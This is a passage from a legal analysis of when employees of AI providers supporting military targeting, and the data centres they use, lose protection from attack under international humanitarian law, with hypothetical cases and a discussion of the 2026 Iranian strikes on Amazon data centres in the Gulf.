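The Israeli Supreme Court took another approach, based on the function a person performs, in its December 2006 judgment on the state's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. Under this approach, people take a direct part if they drive ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, or if they operate or service the fighters' weapons, however far they are from the battlefield. People who give general strategic analysis or logistical support take only an indirect part. For the engineer with the launcher update, the outcome would depend on whether her software is more like a weapon she services or an analyst's report, which the court had no reason to settle in 2006. Decision-support software resembles both, but on the facts given here it is closer to the analyst's report,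 because people still choose the target and fire.

Some states, including the United States, prefer to judge each case on its circumstances. Mačák cites the military lawyers Wallace, Reeves and Powell, who defend this approach as more workable for commanders. Its drawback for a provider's staff is that they cannot know in advance which test an enemy will apply to them, so a sensible employer would plan for the broader tests even if it thinks the ICRC is right.

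### Palantir's engineers

The most detailed published application of the three criteria to AI targeting staff is Keskin Kalyon's, from July 2026. She chose Palantir because more is publicly known about its role in the Iran war than about other firms'. The company traditionally sends "forward deployed engineers", civilian employees who work closely with customers, to install and configure its software. In her view, using AI to produce and rank target lists that lead to deadly strikes meets the threshold of harm. The company's defence contracts and its chief executive's statements may show a belligerent nexus for the company, but Keskin Kalyon refuses to attribute that nexus to every employee, since someone who maintains Palantir's software for a civilian hospital has no part in the war.

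On causation, she starts from the ICRC's test and asks how specific the operation must be. People who supply tactical information for a specific operation clearly take a direct part. She would also include some staff who cannot connect their work to any one strike. She argues that an engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be preparing a predetermined operation, namely the American targeting campaign as a whole. On her account, most Palantir employees remain protected, including those who build its general AI infrastructure, its general data scientists and its personnel department.

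Keskin Kalyon's campaign-wide reading is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's guidance, which expressly excludes the preparation of "a general campaign of unspecified operations". A list of 13,000 targets over 38 days looks a lot like such a campaign. She relies on Melzer's remark that military trainers can take a direct part without knowing exactly when or where the act they are training people for will happen. But his trainer prepares people for one predetermined act, while the engineer in her example works on thousands of strikes, most of which nobody has planned yet.

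Her conclusion is also narrower than the argument that leads to it. In it, she describes the people who lose protection as those operating Maven and similar systems to provide real-time tactical intelligence integral to concrete operations, which fits the guidance well. An engineer who sits with the planners and runs the queries that produce tonight's target list is analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces, so she loses protection even without the campaign-wide reading. An engineer who keeps the software running for whoever may use it next month would be a target only under that reading, which would expose many people on both sides of any future war to attack.

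The report by Greipl and colleagues deals mostly with hackers, phone apps and cybersecurity firms, but parts of it are useful here. A civilian can take a direct part in hostilities by providing exact coordinates for a specific military objective as part of a concrete operation to attack it. A civilian may also do so by providing information that is the main basis for an attack and is clearly linked to it in time. In contrast, Greipl and colleagues compare the staff of companies that build malicious software or look for unknown flaws in other people's programs to munitions workers, who do not take a direct part by making and selling arms. They hold this view even when the company passes the flaws to a warring state.

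Employees who defend networks fall between the two. Sharing warnings about cyber threats to protect civilian systems is not direct participation, but sharing them to protect a military objective might be. So a provider's security team may be at risk while its model developers are not, even if the provider assumes the opposite because it sees the team's work as purely defensive.

### Work done months before a strike

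General-purpose models take months to build, and a strike may use a version whose developers have long since moved to other projects. The delay alone does not make their participation indirect. Someone who lays a mine causes its explosion directly, however long it lies there. The ICRC also treats loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack the next day as direct participation, even if the pilots will choose the target only in the air. But moving bombs from the factory to a storehouse for unspecified use is indirect participation.

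The bomb loaders are preparing a particular mission, even though they do not know what the bombs will hit. An AI engineer is in the same position if, for example, she trains an image model on photographs of a compound so that drones can recognise it in a raid that commanders have already planned. She takes a direct part even if the raid is weeks away and nobody has told her the date. Ordinary pre-training, the months in which every large model learns generally from text and images, is not tied to a particular mission. Neither is fine-tuning a model to read military reports better, if the army will use it for anything from supply orders to air strikes.

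The hard cases come from continuous updating. A team that ships a new version every night during a campaign will sometimes fix a fault that spoiled yesterday's strikes and would spoil tomorrow's. The same code change may answer two different requests. An engineer who responds to "the model confuses two types of radar" is improving a capacity, but one who corrects the output in response to "we strike these six radars at dawn and the model has two of them wrong" is helping to execute an attack.

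### Staff who do not know

Because large technology companies divide work finely, someone who labels vehicles in aerial photographs may not know that the customer is an army. The ICRC makes an exception for civilians who are totally unaware of the role they are playing, such as a driver who does not know that his cargo is a remote-controlled bomb. He keeps his protection from attack, and an attacker must count his death when weighing the harm to civilians. The labeller would usually not need this exception, because labelling images for general use does not meet the causation requirement for direct participation. The exception would help her if the images came from one planned operation and her employer had hidden this from her.

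The exception for civilians who are totally unaware of their role is narrow. An engineer who knows that her ranking tool serves an air campaign does not qualify just because she never sees a target. Disapproving of the war does not exempt her either. German federal prosecutors took the same view in 2010, when they closed their investigation into an air strike on fuel tankers. According to Mačák, they reasoned that civilians lose protection because they objectively pose a military threat, whatever they intend. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals, however, include intent in their tests for direct participation.

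An employee who defends a power company's network during a war may not know whether the intruder is a criminal gang or an enemy army, and Greipl and colleagues think this makes it questionable whether her work has the nexus. Jonathan Horowitz of the ICRC, cited by Keskin Kalyon, points out that warring parties will also struggle to distinguish a technician who does not know the military effect of her work from one who designed her work to have that effect.

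### Whose act is a model's output?

A human analyst who picked a launcher out of drone footage and sent its position to a waiting crew would be taking a direct part in hostilities. When a model does this, no person has performed that act, and the law has no category for software as a participant. Article 51 refers to civilians, and the guidance concerns specific acts by individuals. The ordinary rules for machines do not support treating the model's developers as if they had personally produced all of its output.

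Those rules attribute what a machine does to the person who used it. A mine's explosion counts as the act of the person who laid it, not of its designer. Greipl and colleagues reason similarly about phone apps that let civilians report enemy movements or join cyberattacks. Installing such an app is not direct participation, whatever the app does in the background, and participation depends on how the person then uses it. Rodenhäuser and colleagues, who include several of the same lawyers, picture a future war in which citizens feed sightings of an approaching enemy into an AI platform for military decisions. On the report's reasoning, a person who uploads the exact position of a tank that gunners are waiting to hit may take a direct part, but the thousands who have only installed the app do not.

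Applied to targeting software, this means looking for a person who used the model for a particular attack. That will usually be the officer who typed the request, who as a soldier is already a lawful target. The provider's engineer can take a direct part only through her own acts, such as writing the request for him, correcting the answer or judging whether it was good enough to act on. An automated system may therefore do the work of twenty analysts without making any civilian a lawful target, as civilian analysts doing that work would have been. This result is right for this rule because shooting a developer after delivery would not stop the model from running, though some people will find it too generous to the provider.

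A provider that runs the model on its own servers is a little closer to the attack, since its staff keep the service running while the officer uses it. Keeping a general service running still resembles supplying electricity, which the ICRC treats as indirect participation. But an on-call operator who acts on instructions from headquarters during an attack, for example by moving computing power to the job that is tracking the target, resembles the computer specialists in the drone example.

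### How long the loss of protection lasts

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. For people who travel to fight, the ICRC counts the journey to and from a specific hostile act as part of that participation. An engineer at a keyboard usually makes no such journey, so the period covers carrying out the act and any preparation integral to it. Greipl and colleagues consider a cyber operation that takes effect only after a delay. Many lawyers would say that the civilian who launched it remains a lawful target while she still controls its deployment or effects. By analogy, an engineer who has set up a task for a particular strike would remain a lawful target while she can still steer or recall it.

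A civilian can therefore lose and regain protection repeatedly, which lawyers call the revolving door. Suppose a provider posts an engineer to a headquarters for 30 days, and she spends four hours a day on work for specific strikes. On the ICRC's view, the enemy may target her during those 120 of the 720 hours, but not while she sleeps. The ICRC defends the revolving door as a deliberate part of the law, because a civilian's past acts don't reliably predict what she will do next.

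Schmitt thinks this makes no military sense, since it protects a part-time fighter better than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack even while he sleeps. On his view, a civilian who has taken a direct part remains a target until she clearly opts out, through a long absence from the hostilities or a definite act of withdrawal. That would expose the engineer to attack for all 720 hours, and perhaps at home afterwards. The Israeli court took a middle position. It rejected the government's argument that the time limit bound only parties to the treaty, but it allowed attacks between hostile acts on someone who has made an armed group his home and commits one act after another. A contractor who does such work as a permanent role may also lose civilian status for these purposes, which depends on the role rather than on single acts.

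The law still limits what an enemy may do to a civilian who has lost protection. The ICRC holds that the attacker should use no more force than it needs, and gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an air force. If the enemy firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest him instead of attacking him. The Israeli court likewise required less harmful means where they were available. Schmitt answers that no state practice supports this extra restriction. The rule would seldom help a provider's staff in any case, since they normally work among their own side's troops or in another country, where the enemy cannot arrest them.

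### What an attacker must assume in doubt

An enemy commander will almost never have the support tickets and shift rosters that would show what an engineer is doing. The ICRC requires him to do everything feasible to find out, and to presume in case of doubt that a civilian is not taking a direct part. He has to weigh the intelligence he has, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do to his own forces or to civilians, but he does not need the certainty of a criminal court.

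This presumption is disputed. Additional Protocol I expressly covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian. The ICRC extends the same caution to doubt about what a known civilian is doing, and the Tallinn Manual's experts split over that extension. Schmitt accepts that an attacker should hold back when the doubt would make a reasonable soldier hesitate. But he puts the risk of a reasonable mistake on a civilian who has taken part before and has since stopped. If the enemy had no way of knowing she had stopped, such a mistake is not a violation.

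All these positions give much the same result for someone the enemy has never identified as a participant. A company badge does not show what an employee is doing, and neither does a job title such as "forward deployed engineer", which covers both people who configure dashboards and people who help build that night's target list. A list of hostile companies, like Iran's, cannot replace knowledge about the individual. By the time an attacker learns that an engineer worked on a particular strike, her participation has usually ended, and on the ICRC's view she is protected again.

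### The staff in cases A to F

The table shows whether the provider's staff are likely to be taking a direct part in hostilities in each case. "Broader readings" means Keskin Kalyon's campaign-wide reading and Schmitt's test of criticality.

| Case | Staff in question | Under the ICRC's guidance | Under the broader readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | Researchers who trained and published the model | Keep protection | Keep protection |
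| B: ordinary commercial access | Help desk and service operators | Keep protection, unless one of them helps with a particular attack | Mostly the same |
| C: adapted government model | Engineers who adapted it before delivery | Keep protection | Keep it on Keskin Kalyon's reading; arguable on Schmitt's |
| D: embedded engineer | The engineer at headquarters | Loses it while she works on specific attacks | Probably loses it for much of the posting |
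| E: analysis run by the provider | The analysts | Lose it while they do the analysis | Lose it, on Schmitt's view until they clearly withdraw |
| F: case C after warnings | Managers and engineers | Keep protection | As in case C |

In case A, the researchers designed a model that an army later adopted, without any link to a particular operation. Their work does not meet the test of causation, so it does not matter that they are also unaware of the army's use. Even under a strict version of Schmitt's test, it would be hard to argue that a model millions of people can download is critical to one force's violence.

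Case B is nearly as clear. Summaries of intercepted calls can lead to strikes, but the provider's staff do not write or choose the summaries. An employee who answers a ticket about a failed login is supplying a service, not taking a direct part in hostilities. That would change if the ministry called during a raid and the employee helped find the phone of a man whom troops were about to attack. Emergency support for a hostage rescue can also be direct participation, since the rescuers may be fighting the hostage-takers. If the rescue depends on attacking enemy fighters, the support is part of the hostilities even though the aim is to save lives.

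The engineers in case C knew they were adapting a model for military use, perhaps for ranking targets, but they finished before anyone had planned the strikes. For this purpose, they count as weapons designers. Schmitt's test leaves some room for argument if the adaptation was unusually important and the war had already begun. On Keskin Kalyon's reading, the integrator's engineers who help operate the platform are in more danger than the provider's engineers, who delivered their work and left.

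The tests give different answers in Case D. The engineer tunes the system so that it ranks targets better in the current fighting. Under the guidance, her protection depends on whether she is working towards a particular attack, which that description leaves out. If she adjusts the general scoring so that mobile launchers rank above empty barracks, she is improving a capacity, and there is a good argument that she keeps her protection. If planners show her tonight's candidates and she changes the settings until the right ones rank highest, she is assisting with a specific operation. A real posting would include both kinds of work, often on the same day. Keskin Kalyon's campaign-wide reading would count both as direct participation, and Schmitt's probably would too, given how close the engineer's work is to the violence.

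A provider's employee who works at a military headquarters would be unwise to rely on the protection from attack she has when she is not taking a direct part in hostilities. The headquarters is a military objective, so the enemy may bomb it while she is at lunch, provided that the expected harm to her and other civilians is not excessive. Her death counts in that calculation only if she is not taking a direct part at the time.

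In case E the provider's analysts do almost exactly what the ICRC's examples describe. They identify the target and send its coordinates to the force that will attack it, and it doesn't matter that they may work on another continent. Each analyst loses protection from attack while doing this work, but the receptionist in the same office and the executive who signed the contract do not. The case would be less clear if the analysts worked more slowly and only added buildings to a databank that the force might use someday. They would then be closer to the general preparation that the ICRC excludes from direct participation, though the Tallinn experts' approach to gathering information would probably still cover them.

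Case F has the same answer as case C, and people may find that offensive. Like the chief executive described earlier, the managers keep their protection, because knowing about unlawful strikes does not link them more closely to a specific attack. If a manager chose which people the system should mark for the next strike, that act could make him a participant.

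## How the status of civilian contractors changes the answer

Whether an engineer takes a direct part in hostilities depends on what she does, not on who employs her. Her contract still affects how the enemy must treat her if it captures her, and under some arrangements she stops being a civilian. The ICRC cited the outsourcing of military functions to contractors as one reason for writing its 2009 guidance.

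Suppose enemy troops overrun a headquarters and capture a soldier and a company's engineer who have been working on the same target list. The enemy could lawfully have attacked either of them while they worked. It must treat the soldier as a prisoner of war, and it cannot try him for helping to kill its troops. He has combatant immunity, which protects members of a state's armed forces from prosecution for acts of war that comply with IHL. The engineer may also become a prisoner of war if the army had authorised her to be there. But she has no combatant immunity, so the enemy's courts can try her for murder even if the strikes complied with IHL.

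| Person | May the enemy attack her? | Status on capture | Can the enemy prosecute her for taking part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier, including an engineer who has enlisted | At nearly any time | Prisoner of war | No, unless she violated IHL |
| Authorised contractor who only supports the forces | No, though she may die in an attack on the headquarters | Prisoner of war | She has not taken a direct part |
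| Authorised contractor who takes a direct part | While she does so | Prisoner of war on the treaty's wording, though a captor may dispute it | Yes |
| Remote employee who takes a direct part | While she does so | Civilian detainee | Yes |

The table applies to wars between states. In a conflict with an armed group, IHL provides neither prisoner-of-war status nor combatant immunity, though every captive must receive humane treatment.

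### Civilians who accompany the armed forces

Article 4A(4) of the Third Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on prisoners of war, covers people who accompany armed forces without belonging to them. Its examples include war correspondents, supply contractors and civilian members of military aircraft crews. The armed force must have authorised these people and must give them an identity card. The authorisation creates the status, and the card is mainly proof of it. An engineer whom an army posts to its headquarters easily fits this description.

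Prisoner-of-war status provides valuable protections. Prisoners of war need to give little more than a name and date of birth when questioned, and the captor must release them when active hostilities end, unless they face criminal proceedings or are serving a sentence.

The United States gives such contractors a letter of authorization. According to US regulations, as they appeared on the reprint site CustomsMobile in February 2026, these contractors generally work in the direct vicinity of US forces and are routinely co-located with them. They may also receive care at military medical facilities, according to the Department of Defense's *Operational Contract Support (OCS) Outside the United States* (2023).

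It is less clear whether a contractor keeps prisoner-of-war status after taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 4A(4) doesn't make the status conditional on staying out of the fighting. But *FM 6-27* (2019), the joint manual of the US Army and Marine Corps, describes a class of "unprivileged belligerents", who face a combatant's risks but lack a combatant's privileges, including prisoner-of-war status. A captor could argue that the engineer belongs in that class. If there is doubt, the captor must treat her as a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal has decided.

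Capture can be more dangerous for a contractor who is a national of the capturing state. International law does not stop a state from punishing its own nationals whom it captures among enemy forces, and technology companies hire people from all over the world. An engineer with both American and Iranian citizenship would face a much greater risk if captured by Iran than a colleague with only American citizenship.

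### Taking part is not in itself a war crime

According to Greipl and colleagues, most lawyers accept that IHL "neither prohibits nor privileges" direct participation by adult civilians, so taking part is not in itself a war crime. They also record the opposite view. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet referred to an obligation on civilians not to take a direct part, and the British military lawyer Anthony Rogers wrote that those who do so violate the law of war.

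In *Ex parte Quirin*, a 1942 case about German saboteurs who had landed in the United States, the Supreme Court treated unlawful belligerency as an offence that military tribunals could punish. *FM 6-27* notes that lawyers today generally don't call such conduct a war crime, and explains the disagreement as partly one of definition. If the law of war consists only of prohibitions, the power to punish civilians who fight comes from domestic law, but if it also includes grants of authority, the punishment can have an international basis as well.

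An executive, or anyone else at the company, who knowingly sends an engineer to help locate enemy artillery is not an accomplice to a war crime, because helping to locate artillery is not a war crime. If the engineer knowingly helps to aim attacks at civilians, she commits a war crime whatever her status, and prisoner-of-war status would not protect her from trial.

An enemy can charge an analyst with murder or an offence under its computer laws without capturing her, even if she has never left Virginia. Her own government would be very unlikely to hand her over, but she would have to be careful about where she travelled.

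### When a contractor stops being a civilian

An armed force can enlist the people it needs. Greipl and colleagues note that domestic law decides who belongs to a state's regular armed forces, so a legislature or a ministry can turn a company's employees into combatants. Britain has "sponsored reserves", contractors' employees who serve as military reservists when their work takes them on operations. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer and senior figures from Meta and OpenAI.

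An engineer who enlists gains combatant immunity and prisoner-of-war status, but can also be attacked like any other soldier. For reservists, whether they can be attacked this way depends on whether they are on duty. The ICRC's guidance treats deactivated reservists who have returned to civilian life as civilians again, so an executive who spends most of the year at his company does not become a permanent target by holding a commission.

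In the ICRC's view, people can join a state's forces without being enlisted. Contractors stop being civilians if a party to the conflict gives them a continuous combat function within a unit under a command responsible to that party. Such a function is a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC developed this idea mainly for armed groups, which rarely keep membership lists. Someone with such a function is a lawful target for as long as they hold it, and does not regain civilian protection between operations.

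Under the ICRC's guidance, people who only maintain weapons or collect non-tactical intelligence do not have a continuous combat function, so an engineer does not acquire one by keeping a targeting platform running for a year. An analyst who selects targets every working day for the next day's strikes probably does have one. She may also be worse off than a soldier. Enemy forces could attack her at any time, and enemy courts could deny her combatant immunity because she had never enlisted and wore no uniform.

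### Why "mercenary" rarely fits

Almost nobody at an AI provider qualifies as a mercenary under Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, although critics sometimes call companies' staff mercenaries. The article denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, but a person must meet six conditions at once to count as one. He must have been specially recruited to fight in the conflict and must actually take a direct part in it. Private gain must be his main motive, with a promise of pay far above that of comparable soldiers. He must not be a national or resident of a party to the conflict, a member of a party's armed forces, or a soldier sent by another state on official duty.

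Many engineers would meet the pay condition in the definition of a mercenary. But an American working on an American war would not meet the nationality condition, and most company staff were not hired to fight. The closest case would be a specialist from a neutral country, hired by a provider at several times an officer's salary to supply live coordinates for another country's war. Even then, the specialist would mainly lose prisoner-of-war status, since civilians don't have combatant immunity.

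### The American view of contractors

Like the ICRC, the US *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015, December 2016 edition) classes people authorised to accompany the armed forces as civilians for the purposes of attack. But the United States rejects significant parts of the ICRC's guidance and also holds that Article 51(3), as drafted, does not reflect customary law.

The manual uses a list of considerations that may be relevant instead of the three cumulative criteria. They include how much an act harms the enemy, how close it is to the fighting in time and place, how much it matters to the war effort, and whether armed forces have traditionally done such work themselves. None is decisive alone. Direct participation can extend to acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Buying war bonds does not count, while training and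 logistical support may count depending on the context.

A footnote in the manual cites a rule of thumb that W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, proposed in 1989. Under this rule, a civilian may be open to attack if the state exempts her from military service because she is worth more to the war in her civilian job. Parks's example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought the project's more than 900 civilian staff were liable to attack because their work was so important. By the same rule, an engineer would be liable to attack if her employer obtained a draft exemption for her because the army needed her model.

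The manual also treats assembling weapons close to where or when they will be used as direct participation. Distance matters little for software, which can be sent from California to a headquarters in seconds, but timing still matters. An American lawyer could therefore treat an overnight patch differently from an annual release, even if the same team wrote both.

The American approach is broader still for armed groups. Under the manual, someone whose tasks for a group resemble those of a state's combat support or supply troops may count as a functional member and be targetable at all times. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) defends this approach, arguing that the ICRC's would let people who are effectively fighters use the law as a shield while supporting their group. An obvious objection is that a truck driver for an armed group can then be targeted while he sleeps, but a company driver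 doing the same job for the US Army cannot. Defenders can answer that the group's driver has joined an organisation whose purpose is to fight, whereas the company driver works for a business.

Broad tests of who is a lawful target are risky for the United States, which relies heavily on contractors, because an enemy can apply them to American staff. The Department of Defense has since made its manual more cautious about mistakes. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* (2023) describes expanded guidance on deciding who is a lawful target. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

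### What governments may leave to companies

States have tried to limit the problem by deciding which jobs contractors should do. The Montreux Document, which seventeen states including the United States, China and Ukraine finalised in 2008, collects existing law and good practice on private military and security companies without creating new obligations. It defines these companies by the services they provide, whatever they call themselves, and its examples include operating and maintaining weapon systems and advising or training local forces. A provider that sells ordinary access to a model is clearly outside this definition. A provider that posts engineers to a headquarters, or runs targeting analysis itself, would find it hard to argue that it is not covered.

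The document reminds states that they keep their own obligations under IHL when they hire a company. It recommends that they consider, when deciding what to contract out, whether the service could draw the company's staff into direct participation. They should also choose companies with care, require training in IHL, and ensure their courts can try contractors who commit crimes. Companies must comply with the law that binds them, and their managers can be criminally responsible for crimes by staff under their effective control. Greipl and colleagues recommend that states either enlist civilians whose work brings them close to hostilities or at least inform them of the risks and their obligations.

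American rules are more specific. The Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22, issued in 2010 on dividing work between soldiers, officials and contractors, reserves combat operations for the military, including those in which people outside the theatre of war, such as drone crews, operate weapons against an enemy. It does not reserve technical advice on weapon systems or other support that involves no discretion, even if it directly serves combat. A government-wide policy letter of 2011 also lists combat, military command and the direction of intelligence operations among the functions that only government personnel may perform. The US government has been rewriting its procurement regulations since 2025, so a company lawyer should check the wording in force when the contract is signed.

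Under these rules, a contractor may not choose a target, because the choice commits the government to using force. A contractor may prepare the options if an official can genuinely reject them, so the time available for review has some legal weight. If an officer has 86 seconds for each target on a list that a company's engineer has ranked, the engineer may in practice be choosing the targets, even though the officer has the formal power to decide.

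A company can comply fully with its contract and with US workforce rules and still make its staff lawful targets for the enemy. Those rules govern who exercises discretion, but a person can participate directly in hostilities without exercising any. A spotter who relays coordinates exactly as she receives them decides nothing, yet under the Pentagon's own manual, relaying information for an air strike counts as direct participation. Conversely, breaking the workforce rules does not turn lawful strikes into war crimes. Whether a contractor's closeness to the military protects the company in a civil suit is a separate question.

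### The engineer who never leaves home

A typical field contractor repairs vehicles on a base, eats with the soldiers and carries an identity card so that the enemy knows how to treat him if the base is captured. An engineer who supports a platform from another continent has no such card and usually no authorisation to accompany the forces, because she works far from them. The American definition emphasises closeness to the forces, so it fits her poorly.

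Her distance makes capture unlikely, but if the enemy did detain her, perhaps on a business trip, she would generally not be entitled to prisoner-of-war status. She might instead be protected by the Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers civilians in enemy hands but allows their internment for imperative reasons of security. Its nationality conditions would exclude some employees from neutral countries, who would still have the basic guarantees of humane treatment and fair trial in Article 75 of Additional Protocol I.

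A remote engineer who corrects the coordinates for that night's strike takes a direct part in hostilities, and working from a suburban office does not reduce her part. A field mechanic who repairs trucks may be five kilometres from the front and take no direct part. The mechanic has better legal papers but works in a far more dangerous place. The engineer is also harder to recognise, which increases the risk that an enemy will mistake her colleagues for participants.

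### Cases D and E

The engineer in case D, whom the provider sends to military headquarters to tune its system, should have an authorisation and a card before she arrives. She would then have a strong claim to prisoner-of-war status. She could still face trial for any specific attacks she had worked on.

Her exposure to attack depends on what the posting is for. The earlier figure of 120 hours of exposure in a 30-day posting applies if her participation is a series of separate acts. If the army brought her in to correct each night's target list under an officer's direction, the enemy could argue that she has a continuous combat function and is exposed for the whole posting. This argument is weaker if the posting is short or the job is mostly general maintenance. Under American rules she may advise on the settings, but an officer must decide what to strike.

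The analysts in case E, who locate targets and send coordinates from the provider's own offices, are in a worse position because they take a direct part in hostilities as their daily work and normally have no authorisation under Article 4A(4). Whether they have a continuous combat function depends on how the work is organised. If military officers assign their tasks and supervise their shifts, they resemble a military unit, even though a company pays them, and the enemy may be entitled to attack them at any time. If they answer only to the provider's managers, there is a reasonable argument that they remain civilians who lose protection during each task and regain it afterwards.

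American rules also fit case E badly. Calculating the coordinates of a target that an officer has chosen could pass as technical support. But an analyst who searches the intelligence, decides which vehicle is the launcher and sends its position to a crew that will fire without further review comes very close to choosing the target. An armed force that wants this service could put the analysts in uniform, which would give them immunity for lawful strikes but also make them targets at all times. Employees who took jobs at a software company might reasonably refuse.

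## When data centres and offices become military objectives

Engineers and analysts lose protection through their own acts, whereas the status of buildings and servers depends on how people use them. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time of the attack. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer the attacker "a definite military advantage". Everything else is a civilian object, which nobody may attack.

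A tank is a military objective by its nature, and a mountain pass may be one by its location. A data centre will usually qualify, if at all, through its use, meaning what armed forces do with it now, or its purpose, meaning what they intend to do with it later. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026), stress that the particular building has to serve the military, and that a contract between the company and a military is not enough.

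Whether a data centre or office is a military objective does not depend on its owner's guilt. If an army secretly moves its targeting software into a rented server hall, the hall can become a military objective even if the landlord believes the tenant is a civilian business. A chief executive who offers servers to an army does not make them military objectives if the army declines.

Objects also become lawful targets more easily than people do, because the ICRC's requirement of "one causal step" has no equivalent for objects. The Pentagon's manual says that an object's contribution need not be direct or proximate, although a study group of the International Law Association wants a proximate link to the fighting. A munitions factory is a standard example of a military objective, yet its workers remain civilians. Similarly, a data hall that transcribes intercepted calls can be a lawful target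 while its technicians keep their civilian protection, and an attacker must count their likely deaths as civilian harm.

### The Amazon strikes and the Guards' list

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls the strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

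Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that two of the three Emirati zones and one in Bahrain failed at once. According to Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, mobile and phone banking broke down intermittently at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, two payment firms reported disruption, and the taxi and delivery platform Careem needed 48 hours to restore its services fully. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon said in September it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. By then the Bahrain region was effectively offline, though most customers had moved elsewhere.

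Iranian state television said the Guards had attacked to "identify" (The Intercept has "highlight") the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military had used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. On 5 March US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities in the region, belonging to Microsoft, Google and others, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Guards' list of 31 March instead named eighteen whole companies, and the Guards presented it as a response to the killing of Iranians. Al Bawaba's *IRGC threatens strikes on US Tech companies in Gulf* (2026) reported that the list came with a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. It included chipmakers, software firms, JPMorgan, Boeing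 and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, but not Amazon.

On 2 April the Guards claimed to have struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack, and a source told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's operations had been damaged (Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). Dubai called the Oracle claim false (Khaleej Times, *Dubai clarifies reports of Iranian strike on Oracle data centre are false*, 2026). A day later, debris from an interception fell on the facade of Oracle's Dubai building and injured nobody, the Indian newspaper The Tribune reported. On this evidence, the one strike that probably followed the threat hit a company the Guards had not listed.

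### Were the strikes lawful?

Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain created an armed conflict with both states, so IHL governed the strikes. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any military was using the three sites. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on US bases, unless an official authorises an exception. But the sites might have served another state's army, or run AI for nearby forces because distance slows responses. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore decline to reach a final verdict. They say the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no military was using the centres or almost certain to use them.

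Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude on the same thin record that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, takes a middle position, saying that the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful. She points out that an attacker may not strike a facility first and find out afterwards what it was doing. If "identify" is the right translation, Iran's explanation counts against it.

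The strikes look unlawful on the evidence now public, because an attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian, and Iran has published nothing specific about these buildings. A war crime is harder to establish, because a court would need proof of what the people who ordered the strikes knew or believed. The lack of public evidence about military use reveals little about that.

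In late November Iran threatened data centres again, this time for a weaker stated reason. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would respond to new American strikes by attacking data centres that US companies are building in the region, setting off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook (2026), *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). An unfinished data centre could be a military objective only if an armed force planned to use it, and an economic crisis is not in itself a military advantage. The United States holds that objects which sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities, can be military objectives, though many other lawyers reject this view. Even on the US view, Iran would have to show that the data centres help sustain the American war effort, which a fall in share prices would not do.

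American objections to a broad reading are somewhat awkward, though. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that the United States led the expansion of strikes on objects with both civilian and military uses, beginning with Iraq's power grid and bridges in 1991.

### A hospital, a bank and an army in one building

Suppose an army uses 200 of the 10,000 servers in a hall to rank targets, while the others store patient records for three hospitals, process a bank's payments and dispatch taxis. Legally, an object is either civilian or a military objective, and the term "dual-use", which people apply to such buildings, has no legal standing, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. On the prevailing view, the whole hall becomes a military objective because the servers share a building and a network, and a drone cannot single out the 200 that the army uses. A separate building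 next door that serves only civilians would normally stay civilian.

Moffet and Travers object that a bomb that cannot distinguish between military and civilian servers risks being indiscriminate. They rely on a rule in the Tallinn Manual against damaging a mostly civilian data centre when a more focused cyber operation could reach the military servers. The objection is good if the attacker has such an operation available. Otherwise, attacking the hall is not indiscriminate merely because civilians share it, and the harm to them should be counted in the proportionality assessment.

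Klonowska and Schmitt describe two competing views of what belongs in that assessment, one shared by the United States and Israel and the other most prominently defended by the ICRC. The two views apply to this hall as follows.

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians die in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Fire destroys the 9,800 civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
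| The strike damages the building next door | Counts | Counts |
| Patients die because hospitals lose their records | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Bank customers cannot pay for two days | Does not count | Does not count |
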